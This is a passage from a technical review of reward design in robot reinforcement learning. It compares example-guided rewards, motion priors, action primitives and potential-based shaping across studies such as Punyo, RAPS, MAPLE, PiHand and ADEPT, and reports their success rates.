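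A score based only on states avoids this problem. In *D-Shape*, Wang, Warnell and Stone (2022) gave the agent the next state from a single demonstration as a goal, and used the negative distance to that goal as the score. They proved that the best policy stays the same however poor the demonstration is. In small grid worlds, the agent learned faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning and consistently reached the best policy, even when the demonstration took a poor route.

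For Baloo, the designer could record the lift height and joint angles during the example motion and reward the robot for getting closer to them. Holding the box just below the success height would then earn nothing overall, and the bonus of 10 would be enough to make finishing worthwhile.

The robot might learn more slowly with potential-based shaping. Once PPO's critic is accurate, this shaping no longer affects the average update, whereas the guided reward keeps pulling the policy towards the example, which may be why Baloo learned so quickly. Wang and colleagues also used Q-learning and reused past attempts with new goals, while PPO discards its old data. Only a test on the robot's own task would show whether it can still learn to lift with the safer reward.

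### A new motion for each task

For lifting boxes, sketching a motion was probably easier than designing a good set of reward terms. The designer has to choose more numbers for the motion than for the shaped reward, but can replay the motion in the simulator before training and see whether the arms close too early. A mistake in a reward term may show up only after training.

However, each new task needs a new motion, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest learning motions from a few demonstrations by non-experts, or joining learned motions for longer tasks. They also call for a study of how the quality of the motion affects the learned policy. Their own motion was good enough to lift most boxes unaided, so their results give little evidence of what would happen with a poor one.

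For some tasks, a motion would also be much harder to sketch. Johnson, Clawson and Killpack expected their preset hug to fail if a tyre, kayak or ladder lay flat on the floor. The robot would first have to tip the object up, brace it and turn it, which would take more than two arm poses chosen in a few minutes.

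## Two robots trained from a single example motion

Baloo's example motion could lift most boxes unaided, but a guided reward can also work with an example that fails. Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute used a planned motion to train their robot, Punyo, to lift a box, even though the motion itself could not lift it. A second group trained a legged robot to open doors and dishwashers, using one planned motion per task and the same reward function for every task.

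### A plan that failed to lift the box

Punyo is a padded humanoid upper body that can hold things with its arms and chest as well as its hands. The Robot Report describes each of its "paws" as a latex bubble with a camera inside, which estimates force by tracking how a printed dot pattern deforms. In *Plan-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Whole-Body Manipulation*, Zhang, Barreiros and Önol (2023) gave Punyo a light box, 41 cm long and 26 cm high, lying on a table. The robot had to turn the box on end and hold it with its centre 40 cm above the table.

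The example came from a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of poses and contacts leading from the start to the goal. To keep the search manageable, this planner assumes everything moves slowly. It also lets the robot jump instantly from one set of contacts to the next. A real robot has to take its arms off the box to move them, and the box may fall in the meantime.

Zhang and colleagues adjusted the plan to prevent collisions and added a task-specific rule that made the idle left arm support the box between stages. When they replayed the revised plan in a simulator, the robot still failed to lift the box, even though the simulated box matched the one in the plan, so they didn't try the plan on the real robot.

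They kept only the positions of the robot's joints as the example and discarded the planned commands and box positions. Punyo needed looser guidance than Baloo because a reward like Baloo's, which compares commands moment by moment, would have encouraged the robot to attempt the impossible jumps at the planned times.

### A network that judges the style of movement

Zhang and colleagues used adversarial motion priors, a method from computer animation. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish whether two successive sets of joint positions come from the example or from the robot. The robot receives a style reward, a kind of guided reward, when its movements look like the example's.

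Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, give a version of the formula. They train the discriminator to output D = 1 for the example and D = −1 for the robot, and the style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²).

The robot receives a reward of 1 for a movement that the discriminator classifies as the example and 0 for one that it confidently classifies as the robot's. Both networks train together, so as the robot improves, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences. If it can no longer distinguish the robot's movements from the example, its output settles near 0, which gives the robot a reward of 0.75.

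Punyo's total reward at each step is

λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × style reward,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance.

Unlike Baloo's guided reward, the style reward doesn't require the robot to reach each pose at a set time. Punyo can spend longer on one part of the motion or pass through poses that aren't in the plan without losing much reward. But the discriminator's input covers only one step at a time, so it can't check that the stages come in the right order. The input also leaves out the box, so a robot that made the whole lifting motion with empty arms would get the full style reward, and the task reward has to make the robot move the box.

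### Thirteen hand-written terms on a robot dog

Escontrela and colleagues compared a style reward with a detailed hand-written one, a comparison missing from the Punyo and door-opening work. They trained a four-legged robot to move at whatever speed and turning rate a user requested. The task reward covered only speed and turning. They used it alone, with a style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of recorded German shepherd movement, or with 13 terms from an earlier project, most of them penalties for bad habits such as jerky actions and collisions.

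The cost of transport in the table is the mechanical power the robot uses divided by the product of its weight and speed, so lower is better. The range covers four requested speeds from 0.4 to 1.6 m/s.

| Added to the task reward | Speed when asked for 0.8 m/s | Speed when asked for 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | 1.61 | 5.18–14.03 |
| 13 hand-written terms | 0.88 | 1.67 | 1.37–1.54 |
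| Style reward | 0.77 | 1.52 | 0.93–1.12 |

With the task reward alone, the robot kept closest to the requested speed, but it did so by vibrating its feet violently against the ground. This exploited inaccuracies in the simulator and would probably have damaged a real robot. With the other two rewards, the robot missed the requested speed by about 0.06 m/s on average, but the style reward produced a gait that used roughly a quarter to a third less energy.

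A few seconds of example motion replaced 13 hand-written reward terms, at least on this robot. The designers still had to obtain the recordings, map a dog's body onto the robot's, and choose the weights for task (0.35) and style (0.65). They also borrowed the hand-written terms, as Lee and colleagues did for the package task, so tuning those terms for energy use might have narrowed the gap.

### Learning from the failed plan

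Zhang and colleagues trained policies for Punyo with λ = 0.9 and with λ = 1, which removes the style reward. They used three seeds for each value and kept every other setting the same. They then tested the policies in 1,000 simulated environments with varying box weight, size, friction and starting position.

With the task reward alone, the robot pivoted the box but could not hold it at the target height. With a tenth of the reward weight on style, it completed the lift. It also made contacts in a more robust order than the plan's, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the varied boxes used in training. The policy worked on the real robot without further training, though they give no success rate.

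The guided policy also earned more *task* reward than the policy that had trained on nothing else, so the unguided policy had stalled.

The weights of the task reward suggest how the stall arose. Its two positive terms are 0.07/(distance to the target + 0.1) and 0.03/(angle to the target + 0.1), in metres and radians, so the robot can earn at most 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 per step. By a rough calculation, it earns about 0.18 per step with the box where it starts and 0.54 with the box on end below the target. Lifting the box the remaining 20 cm would nearly double the reward per step. But if the robot drops the box, it loses 1 point and the episode ends, so it also loses what it could have earned by leaving the box upright, about 54 points with the discount factor of 0.99. A robot that can't yet lift the box reliably may therefore earn more by not trying.

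This reward also avoids the flaw in Baloo's guided reward. Reaching the target doesn't end the episode, so the robot keeps earning the full task reward as long as it holds the box there. Holding the box at the target earns about 0.4 more per step than leaving it on the table. If the style reward lies between 0 and 1, as in Escontrela and colleagues' version, it adds at most 0.1 per step, so even perfect style can't make up for an unfinished lift.

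The experiment used only three seeds and one value of λ, so it is weak evidence for how large the benefit is. It is better designed than Baloo's in one respect, because its two versions use the same task reward and differ only in the guidance.

The saving in design work is harder to judge. The task reward still had five weighted terms, for distance, angle, effort, the box's speed and failure. None of them concerns how the arms should touch the box, which is what went wrong for Baloo, and a designer could reuse them for most tasks that involve moving an object to a target. Instead of terms for contact, Zhang and colleagues needed a planner, a rule for the left arm and a value for λ.

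### Punyo lifts a water jug

In *Learning contact-rich whole-body manipulation with example-guided reinforcement learning*, Barreiros, Önol and colleagues (2025) extended the method to more objects, including large boxes and a water jug that Punyo lifts onto its shoulder. They again used one example per task and trained entirely in simulation, and they describe the transfer to the real robot as easy. Some policies worked using only joint positions and touch, whereas the 2023 version relied on motion capture to locate the box.

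The source of the example motion also changed. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues argued that human demonstrations were a poor source of such motions, because a person steering the robot remotely can't feel what its arms and chest are touching. But Euro Security's *Robot moves objects with its entire body* (2025) quotes the team as saying that a single remote-controlled demonstration, recorded in simulation, is enough. So a designer without a planner can still use the method if someone can perform the task once.

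Barreiros and colleagues also published their code and training instructions. For each task, the user supplies a model of the object, an example file, a target position and angle, and a range of starting positions. The user also chooses what the policy and the discriminator observe, and whether episodes start from the robot's normal pose or partway through the example. The instructions don't include writing new reward terms, which suggests that the same terms work for every task once the target is set.

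Punyo's success was due partly to its soft body, not just to the reward. According to Euro Security, adding any form of softness raised the success rate by 206% on average, to about three times its former level. Electronics For You's *Robot Learns Human-Like Dexterity* explains that the comparison was with a rigid version of the robot, in which hard parts replaced the air-filled chambers. A stiff robot may therefore need a better example or a stricter reward than a soft one.

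### One reward for doors and dishwashers

*Guided Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-Contact Loco-Manipulation* (Sleiman, Mittal and Hutter, 2024) went further in reusing a reward. A four-legged robot with an arm learned to push through a spring-loaded door, pull one open and walk through, open a heavy dishwasher, and close it. The weights of the reward's 12 terms and the PPO settings were the same for all four tasks.

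A planner computes a separate example motion for each task from a model of the robot and the object, a description of the task, and a list of the parts that may touch, such as the handle, the door's surface, and the robot's gripper and feet. The planner follows the physics of its model, so its motions have no impossible jumps, unlike Punyo's. Each motion took between 7 and 44 seconds to compute on an ordinary processor, with the pull door taking longest.

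Five of the reward terms penalise differences from the example. They grow with the squared error in the position of the robot's body, the direction it faces, its joint angles, the door's angle, and the distance between gripper and handle. The door-angle penalty applies only once the plan has the robot touching the door or about to touch it, and the gripper-distance penalty applies only once the plan calls for a grasp. Six more terms penalise wasteful or jerky movement, and the remaining term rewards progress through the example.

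In effect, the plan decides when each contact term applies, a condition that Baloo's designers had to write by hand.

### An example that waits for the robot

The simplest way to follow an example motion is to play it at a fixed speed and compare the robot with it at each moment. Sleiman and colleagues explain that this fails when the handle slips from the gripper and the spring shuts the door. The example motion continues through the doorway, and the robot gets stuck behind the door trying to follow it.

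They made the speed of the example depend on how closely the robot is following. The phase, φ, is the robot's place in the example, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At normal speed, each step of length dt moves the phase forward by dt/T, where T is the example's duration. Sleiman and colleagues multiply this by a factor for each of three errors, in the body's position, its direction and the door's angle. With their settings, the factor for an error e, in metres or radians, is

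min(10 × exp(−10e²), 1).

The factor is 1 up to an error of about 0.48, so the example runs at full speed. At an error of 0.6 the example runs at about a quarter of full speed, and at 0.8 it has almost stopped. The wide margin matters because the planner worked with one door, while the robot trains on 128 variations with different sizes, handles and hinges. Following the plan exactly would be wrong for most of them.

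Pausing the example isn't always enough, because a robot that loses the handle completely may no longer be able to reach the point where the example stopped. The policy therefore has an extra output that adjusts the phase and can run it backwards. In one pull-door test, the robot lost its grip, moved the example back to an earlier point, took hold of the handle again and finished.

This table gives the success rates over 4,096 simulated episodes with random objects and random pushes. An episode counts as a success if the robot carries out more than 95% of the example.

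| Version | Push door | Pull door | Open dishwasher | Close dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example at fixed speed | 77% | 15% | 53% | 71% |
| Nearest point in the example | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive phase (full method) | 98% | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Full method without the policy's own adjustment | 97% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Full method without joint angles in the example | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

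The automatic pause accounts for nearly all of the gain. The policy's own adjustment barely changed these averages, presumably because the robot rarely lost contact completely. Joint angles were essential for every task except pushing a door, since the others require the robot to use its feet on the object as well as its arm. An example that covered only the paths of the body and the door left too much for the robot to discover.

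On the real robot, each of the four policies succeeded in all six of its runs. A motion-capture system supplied the position of the handle and the angle of the door or dishwasher. Six successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54% for any one task, though 24 successes across the four tasks are more reassuring. The robot sometimes fell when it started too close to the object or too far from it.

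### Standing still to collect the guided reward

The row of zeros comes from a method that compares the robot with whichever point of the example is closest to its current state, a plausible way to let a slow robot catch up. In every setup that Sleiman and colleagues tried, the phase, or matched point in the example, got stuck somewhere along the path. They suspect that the policy learned to hold it there because a robot that stays close to one point of the example avoids the tracking penalties.

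If they are right, the legged robot learned to stall. Baloo could also have earned more reward by stalling under its guided reward, but it did not learn to do so. Unlike Baloo, the legged robot had no separate reward for finishing, so under nearest-point matching it earned no extra reward by moving on.

The full method discourages stalling with a progress term weighted at 25, compared with 0.2 for most of the tracking penalties. The robot earns the most when it follows the example closely and keeps to the original schedule. If it falls behind by half the length of the example, the term drops to about 8% of its maximum. Sleiman and colleagues used this term only with the adaptive phase, so the zeros may be due as much to the missing progress reward as to nearest-point matching.

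A later study supports that reading. Shirai, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Non-prehensile Manipulation with Force and Vision Feedback Using Optimization-based Demonstrations*, also matched a robot to the nearest point of a planned example, judged by the object's position. Their reward included separate terms for turning or moving the object towards its goal and for getting it there, and the robot learned all three tasks.

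### How good the example has to be

Shirai and colleagues also tested how the content of the example affects learning, a question Zhang and colleagues had left open. Their robot tipped a box upright against a wall, did the same without a wall, and pushed an object across a table. They compared the task reward alone with two kinds of planned example. One accounted only for geometry, so it gave positions that the robot and box could occupy. The other also accounted for force and friction, and gave the direction in which the robot should press.

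Over three seeds, the examples with forces led to the fastest learning. They were also the only version that worked for pivoting without a wall. Position-only guidance and the plain task reward both failed there, so an example can leave out what makes a task hard.

The difference also appeared on a real robot pivoting a box against a wall. The researchers gave each policy a figure for the box's weight that was correct in one test, too low in another and too high in a third. The policy trained with forces succeeded in all 15 attempts. The policy trained with positions alone succeeded in all five attempts with the correct figure, two of five with the low one and none of five with the high one.

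Punyo's example motion contained no forces and wasn't physically possible, but it was still good enough to train from. The robot's soft arms may be part of the reason, since they press against a box over a wide area without precise control. Shirai and colleagues' planner assumes that everything is rigid and moves in one plane.

Better examples didn't simplify Shirai and colleagues' reward. The version with forces has four terms for the task and smoothness and adds three more, one of which rewards contact between the object and the table or wall. They also generated 5,000 examples per task, although the planner took less than nine minutes to produce each set on 30 processor cores.

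### What the planner costs

Sleiman and colleagues argue that learning to pull open a spring-loaded door without an example would require careful hand-written rewards. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their table only compares ways of following an example. It shows that the adaptive phase works much better than a fixed speed, but it can't show how much work a designer saves compared with ordinary shaping.

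Their evidence that the method saves work is that they used the same reward and training settings for four tasks. A designer who already has the planner can move from a door to a dishwasher by supplying a new model and a new list of contacts, waiting under a minute for the plan, and training for about six hours. Baloo's shaped reward, by contrast, would need new conditions for each kind of object.

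However, the four tasks are closely related, since the robot swings a panel on a hinge in each of them. The doors also had fixed handles. When Sleiman and colleagues added a latch that the robot had to release first, it learned to push the handle down but rarely got the door open. They suggest changing the training method to fix this, so even a small addition to a task can again require work that the shared reward had made unnecessary. They also expect that tasks where the robot may need a completely new plan midway, such as rearranging several objects, would require a planner that runs while the robot works.

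This approach also requires building a planner. Sleiman's group had developed theirs in an earlier project, and it depends on a detailed model of how the robot and the object move. A laboratory with many similar tasks can spread that work across them, but for a single task, writing a few reward terms may well be quicker.

### Examples without a reward for resemblance

Some newer methods use the example as training data and give no reward for staying close to it. In *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL*, a planner generates many attempts in simulation. Training mixes these attempts with the robot's own experience and uses only sparse task rewards, so the robot can't gain reward by stalling near the example. The resulting policies also ran on hardware. A designer still has to adjust the planner for each task, but can do so quickly and before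 any training.

A single demonstration may be enough for this approach too. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) reports that AutoSERL achieved a 100% success rate on insertion tasks with real robots and consistently beat an older method that started with 20 demonstrations. In *Combining exploration and imitation in contact-rich task learning*, Elstner, Kyrkjebø and Stoelen (2026) combined human demonstrations with the robot's own exploration to teach a soft arm to open a door, with little task-specific engineering.

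Designers can also avoid a long list of reward terms without using an example motion. *WoCoCo* (2024) trained a humanoid this way to move boxes, leap between obstacles, dance and climb. It divides each task into a sequence of contacts, and the designer adds only one or two terms specific to the task. The designer specifies the order of the contacts and the robot has to discover the movements between them, whereas Sleiman and colleagues' planner works out both from a list of possible contacts.

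## Robot arms that choose from ready-made movements

Baloo's designers used a motion primitive as an example to imitate. Designers can also let a robot choose primitives as its actions, hoping it can then learn from a sparse reward, with no intermediate rewards to exploit. This worked in some experiments, but other systems kept dense rewards, and one needed an extra reward term to make its primitives useful.

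### One decision in place of many motor commands

A parameterised primitive is a short program for a movement, with a few numbers, called arguments, that the policy sets. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning via Parameterized Action Primitives* (Dalal, Pathak and Salakhutdinov, 2021) introduces RAPS, a library of these primitives for simulated robot arms. The lifting primitive has one argument, the distance to rise. One of the grasping primitives has four, which set the horizontal position (two numbers), how far the arm descends and how far the gripper closes. The policy receives a camera image, picks a primitive and sets its arguments. A conventional controller then steers the arm towards the resulting target for a fixed number of motor commands before the policy chooses again.

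Suppose an arm is rewarded only if it lifts a block 10 cm. If each raw motor command moves it 1 cm, it needs at least ten commands in a row that move up and keep the gripper closed. If a random command does both a quarter of the time, the probability of ten in a row is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million, even after the gripper has reached the block.

With ten primitives to choose from, the arm needs only two good choices, a grasp and then a lift. If one random grasp in 100 lands close enough to the block and half of all lifts are high enough, a random pair of choices succeeds with probability (1/10 × 1/100) × (1/10 × 1/2), or one in 20,000. An episode of five choices contains four consecutive pairs, so about one episode in 5,000 earns the reward. These probabilities are invented, but the gap is so wide that even large changes to them would not close it.

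A late reward also counts for more when an episode has fewer decisions. When Dalal and colleagues timed both approaches on a real arm, an episode had either five primitives or 500 raw commands. With the discount factors they used in training, a reward of 1 at the last decision is worth 0.8⁴ (about 0.41) at the start of an episode with primitives, but 0.99⁴⁹⁹ (less than 0.01) at the start of one with raw commands.

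For Baloo, one primitive could be the whole example motion, which already lifted most boxes unaided. A policy that adjusted the motion's height and decided when to retry might need only the sparse reward, but nobody has tested this on the robot.

### Sparse rewards in a simulated kitchen

Dalal and colleagues used a sparse reward for every task. In a simulated kitchen they compared raw commands with primitives under three algorithms: PPO, SAC and Dreamer, which learns to predict the effects of its actions. Each cell in the table gives the success rate with raw commands, then with primitives.

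| Kitchen task | Dreamer | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the kettle | 0.80 → 0.93 | 0.33 → 0.80 | 0.33 → 1.00 |
| Slide a cabinet open | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 1.00 | 0.66 → 1.00 |
| Flick the light switch | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.86 → 0.67 | 0.27 → 1.00 |
| Open the microwave | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.33 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.66 |
| Turn a stove dial | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 1.00 | 0.27 → 1.00 |
| Open a hinged cabinet | 0.00 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 1.00 |

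Primitives helped most with the hinged cabinet, where the arm has to grasp the door and pull it open to 90°. It never managed this with raw commands. Primitives did worse only on the light switch under SAC, and this may be chance, since each of the three seeds had five attempts.

On Metaworld, a benchmark of 50 tabletop tasks, Dalal and colleagues report that the arm solved 43 tasks with primitives and 21 with raw commands, although they also describe the 43 as tasks that it solved or made progress on. They gave some of the raw-command runs the benchmark's own shaped, dense reward, but those runs still failed to fit a nut over a block or take it off again. The runs with primitives succeeded at both tasks with the sparse reward.

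Every episode in the kitchen and Metaworld tests starts from the same arrangement, so a memorised sequence of five choices could be enough to succeed. Dalal and colleagues also changed the discount factor and some other training settings for the primitives, so the actions were not the only difference. They report that their choice of discount factor improved the results.

A sparse reward also does not specify how the arm should complete the task. The arm can turn the stove dial by pushing it without gripping it. This is harmless in a kitchen simulator, but the same gap in the reward let a humanoid throw its package.

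### A reward for aiming at the right object

Nasiriany, Liu and Zhu tested a similar system, MAPLE, in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks* (2021). Its arm can reach, grasp, push, open its gripper or carry out a single motor command. Reaching, grasping and pushing take up to 15 or 20 commands each, and most episodes last 150 commands.

MAPLE did not use sparse rewards. It kept a dense reward for progress on each task and added an affordance score, which rewards the robot for using a primitive near a suitable object. At each decision the robot receives

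task reward + 3 × affordance score.

A grasp scores 1 if the robot aims within 3 cm of something it can grasp, and the score falls slowly beyond that distance. If the distances are in metres, a grasp aimed 13 cm away scores 0.90 and one aimed 53 cm away scores 0.54. The designers had to specify the suitable targets for each task. In a tidying task, these were a can for grasping, a box for pushing and a bin for reaching.

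The affordance score is a dense helper reward, but it probably gives the robot no reason to stall. Single commands and opening the gripper always score 1, so the robot can earn the full score at any stage of the task, and success does not end the episode. In effect, the score only penalises badly aimed primitives.

The table gives success rates over five seeds.

| Task | Single commands only | Primitives only | Both (MAPLE) |
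|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a door | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick and place a can | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Wipe a table | 18% | 42% | 42% |
| Stack two cubes | 38% | 99% | 98% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 0% | 93% | 99% |
| Tidy two objects away | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| Insert a peg | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When the robot could use only single commands, it never got past the first stage in most tasks, even with the same dense task reward. With primitives, it got past that stage. Inserting a peg still required single commands as well, because it takes small corrections that none of the primitives provides. Wiping remained hard for every version, although Nasiriany and colleagues describe all the tasks as solved.

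The jump in average success from 19% to 90% reflects both the primitives and the affordance score, an addition to the reward that hints at where to aim. When Nasiriany and colleagues removed the affordance score, the robot failed to pick and place the can even with its primitives. It also failed when they removed the grasping or the reaching primitive. The version with single commands had no comparable hint, because a single command scores 1 wherever the arm is.

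The policy also has to respond to what happens in the scene. A version that chose each primitive by elapsed time alone averaged 41%.

In Jiang, Wu and colleagues' *HACMan++* (2024), the policy picks both a primitive and a point in the scene to apply it to, such as a spot on the object's surface. A version modelled on RAPS, with the same primitives but no choice of point, did well at lifting a cube but struggled with stacking, peg insertion and objects of varied shape. *HACMan++* moved 89% of its training objects, and 85% of objects from new categories, to a target pose in another bin. On a real robot, it succeeded in 176 of 240 attempts. But Jiang and colleagues, too, used dense rewards in training, either the benchmarks' own or one based on the object's distance from its goal.

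### Movements learned from people

A gripper needs only a few ready-made movements, or primitives. A pair of human-like hands has about a hundred joint movements to coordinate, so writing good primitives for them would be much harder. *PiHand* (Berndt, Xie and colleagues, 2026) learned the primitives from recordings of people handling everyday objects.

They first trained expert policies to reproduce the recordings in a physics simulator, then trained one network to imitate all the experts. This network, the prior, takes the state of the hands and object and the object's intended path, and proposes a hand movement as 64 numbers. For a new task, a policy trained with PPO adjusts those numbers within a set limit, and a fixed decoder turns the result into joint movements. The policy still chooses among movements that somebody else has supplied, although they are not a list of named primitives.

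In the main task, the hands have to pick up an unfamiliar object from a table and move it along a given path. The reward at each step is exp(−10L), where L is the average distance, in metres, between points on the object's surface and where they should be. The reward is 0.82 when the object is 2 cm out of place and 0.37 when it is 10 cm out. This reward is dense, but it depends only on the object's position and orientation and has no terms for approaching, touching or holding it.

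Berndt and colleagues compared the prior with direct control of the joints and with a prior learned from hand movements without any objects. Neither alternative learned anything useful from the object reward within six hours, so the researchers gave each a curriculum of three difficulty levels and a pre-grasp reward, which for the first 40 steps rewarded hand positions close to a recorded pose.

| Version | Help beyond the object reward | Success, GRAB objects | Success, DexYCB objects |
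|---|---|---|---|
| Direct joint control | Pre-grasp reward and curriculum | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Prior from hand movements alone | Pre-grasp reward and curriculum | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Prior from hands and objects | None | 74.0% | 77.7% |

GRAB and DexYCB are two collections of recorded grasps, and the test objects were new to the policies. On GRAB, the full prior's results also varied least over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points compared with 3.1 and 4.7 for the other two, and it matched the best baseline result with about a tenth of the training. Most of the benefit came from knowing how hands move around objects, which is roughly what Baloo's approach and contact terms were meant to capture, while knowing only how hands move barely helped.

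Much of the success still depended on learning. Without further training, the prior succeeded only 30.8% of the time on GRAB, whereas Baloo's example motion needed almost no improvement.

Berndt and colleagues had to design rewards again when they moved to catching a thrown object, a task outside the recordings. They added a reward term for keeping the fingertips close to the object. The policies learned to send one hand out early and move it alongside the object for the whole flight, because they earned reward at every step the fingertips were close. The prior also encouraged this, since a hand is always near the object in the recordings. Berndt and colleagues cut the closeness term to a tenth of its weight until the object reached the point of interception, and penalized fast wrist movements before then. The final policy caught 87% of new objects, compared with 43% with direct joint control.

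### How earlier training changes a grasp

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, instead supplied the movements by first training a robot on an easier task. A simulated arm with a multi-fingered hand learned to pick up simple shapes and bring them to a target position and angle. The researchers then trained the same arm further, this time to insert a peg into a board.

They also trained policies for insertion from scratch with the same reward. It has one term for keeping the hand close to the object and one for bringing the object to its goal, so it doesn't specify how to hold the peg. Some of the policies trained from scratch made the hand pinch the peg between its index and little fingers, or curl up most of its fingers and hold the peg with one. After the earlier training, the fingers wrapped around the peg. The researchers selected these examples and don't count how often each grasp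 occurred, but the examples show that the behaviour depended on where the policy started as well as on the reward.

Earlier training can also instil grasps that hinder a later task. In training on the first task, the hand sometimes learned to hold the peg from below, which works for moving the peg but blocks insertion. Further training removed this grasp and taught the robot to flip an upside-down plate, which it had not managed before.

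Training was much more reliable when it built on the earlier training. All five of these runs reached the end of a schedule of 50 difficulty levels, while most of the ten runs from scratch stalled early. This required careful settings, above all a learning rate 100 times lower than the original. When Lee, Yin and colleagues continued training at the original rate, success fell to zero within a few updates.

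The reward for the first task took some engineering. The robot earns the goal term only while its thumb and at least one other finger press on something with more than 1 newton of force, and it receives a bonus of 0.01 per step for that contact. The goal term is worth 5 per step when the object is exactly at its goal, or 500 times the bonus. Unlike Baloo's contact reward, this bonus is far too small to compete with the goal term. The designers had to get the contact reward right only once, because the ADEPT robot no longer needed one to learn insertion.

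On real robots, policies that relied on cameras inserted pegs in three to five of ten attempts and placed a dish in a rack in six of ten. On a robot with touch sensors in its fingertips, successful insertions rose from three in ten attempts to eight in ten.

### The cost of supplying the movements

Building the designer's knowledge into the actions still takes work. Dalal and colleagues describe their primitives as easy to design and reusable without modification. The simplest ones, such as lifting and pushing, worked in all three sets of tasks. But each set had its own version of the primitive for reaching and grasping an object, and the designers tuned the number of motor commands per primitive for each set.

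Learned movements replace some of this programming with data and computing. *PiHand* used 4,854 recorded sequences, up to six hours of training for each expert (with two experts per object), and another 24 hours to build the prior. One of the three terms in its experts' reward was still for contact. For *ADEPT*, Lee, Yin and colleagues report 8 billion simulated steps of earlier training and another 3 billion for each new task. However, the 8 billion covers only one of the 16 policies they trained side by side. At their reported speed, 25 hours of this parallel training comes to about 108 billion steps for one of their two robots. As with Sleiman and colleagues' planner, this much preparation makes sense only if it is used for many tasks.

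A library also limits what the robot can do. Dalal and colleagues note that moving in a circle, for example, is awkward to build from movements towards fixed targets. They included a general primitive that moves the gripper by any chosen amount, and without it the arm could not open the hinged cabinet. In *PiHand*, the limit on adjustments helped keep the policy from using both hands for almost everything, which it began to do when Berndt and colleagues loosened the limit, although success rose slightly.

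The robot can still use a good primitive at the wrong time. MAPLE's policies succeeded in 93% of attempts at stacking and 83% at tidying on a real robot, and most of the failures came from repeating poor grasps or reaching the limit of a joint. A further weakness of RAPS is that a primitive always runs to its end once it has started. If Baloo had a primitive for closing both arms, with no wait built in, it could grasp too early in a single decision and would be unable to stop as the box began to tip. The original contact reward would also encourage this early grasp. Jiang and colleagues prevented some mistimed choices with a fixed rule that allows two of their movement primitives only while the gripper is holding something, but a person has to think of such rules.

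Other researchers are trying to automate more of this work. Nayyar, Shah and Srivastava (2025), in *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, note that methods for parameterised actions typically rely on engineering for each domain. In their own method, built for long tasks with sparse rewards, the agent learns where it needs to distinguish states and arguments finely. *RoboCode* (2026) learns reusable pieces of movement from robot demonstrations, which somebody still has to provide, but it needs no hand-designed primitives or task rewards at that stage. It combines several pieces in each short stretch of motion, and across five simulated tasks it found pieces that different tasks could share.

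None of these studies measured how long the design work took. Nasiriany and colleagues say that each primitive needed only a handful of lines of code, but code length is a poor guide to the time they spent choosing and testing the primitives or defining suitable targets for the affordance score. An experiment like Booth and colleagues' could give one group an hour to write reward terms and another an hour to write primitives for the same robot, then compare how well the robots learned.

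## Walking and bar-swinging robots: which form of progress reward works

The robots described so far differed in task and body as well as reward, so it is hard to tell how much the form of a reward matters. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) kept the robot and task fixed and compared two ways of rewarding good posture. In *Robust Brachiation on a Life-Sized Dual-Arm Robot Using Waypoint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Iwata, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of rewarding a hand for moving along a path.

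### Rewarding a posture or an improvement in posture

Jeon and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run and turn at requested speeds. Its base reward was up to 10 per step for matching the requested speed and up to 5 for the turning rate, with a penalty of 100 for losing control and smaller penalties for effort and jerky movement. They then added scores for three aspects of posture:

- an upright torso
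- a body height close to 0.6 m
- legs that are symmetrical and point straight ahead.

Direct shaping gives the robot these scores at every step, while the potential-based version gives it only the change in each score since the previous step. Jeon and colleagues tuned the weights of each version separately, then trained ten policies with each version and ten with the base reward alone.

| Version | Variance between runs | Behaviour |
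|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | 2.025 | Legs turned inward, often lost control in fast turns |
| Direct shaping | 1.905 | Normal legs, average body height 0.596 m |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.946 | Normal legs, average body height 0.639 m |

All three versions earned similar base reward by the end of training, which took about half an hour. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher, while direct shaping finished slightly below the version trained on the base reward alone. With ten runs per version, a standard test would rule out chance as the explanation for the lower variance only if one variance were about four times the other.

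The clearer benefit of the potential-based terms was that they were easier to tune. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one posture term at a time, from a tenth to ten times the tuned value. The potential-based terms worked about equally well across this range. With large weights on the direct terms, the robot held its posture but ran less well. The direct upright term did the most harm, because a running robot's torso naturally leans and sways.

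The body heights show the same difference. The designers had picked a target of 0.6 m by hand, and direct shaping kept the robot almost exactly at that height. With potential-based shaping, the robot ran about 4 cm higher and earned slightly more base reward, so the designers' guess may have been a little low. With direct shaping, designers have to get such guesses right or retrain with new ones.

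### Why the safe form can teach slowly

For their potential-based shaping, Jeon and colleagues rewarded Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of the γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that the theorem requires, because they found that training could become unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term. PPO still used a discount factor of 0.99.

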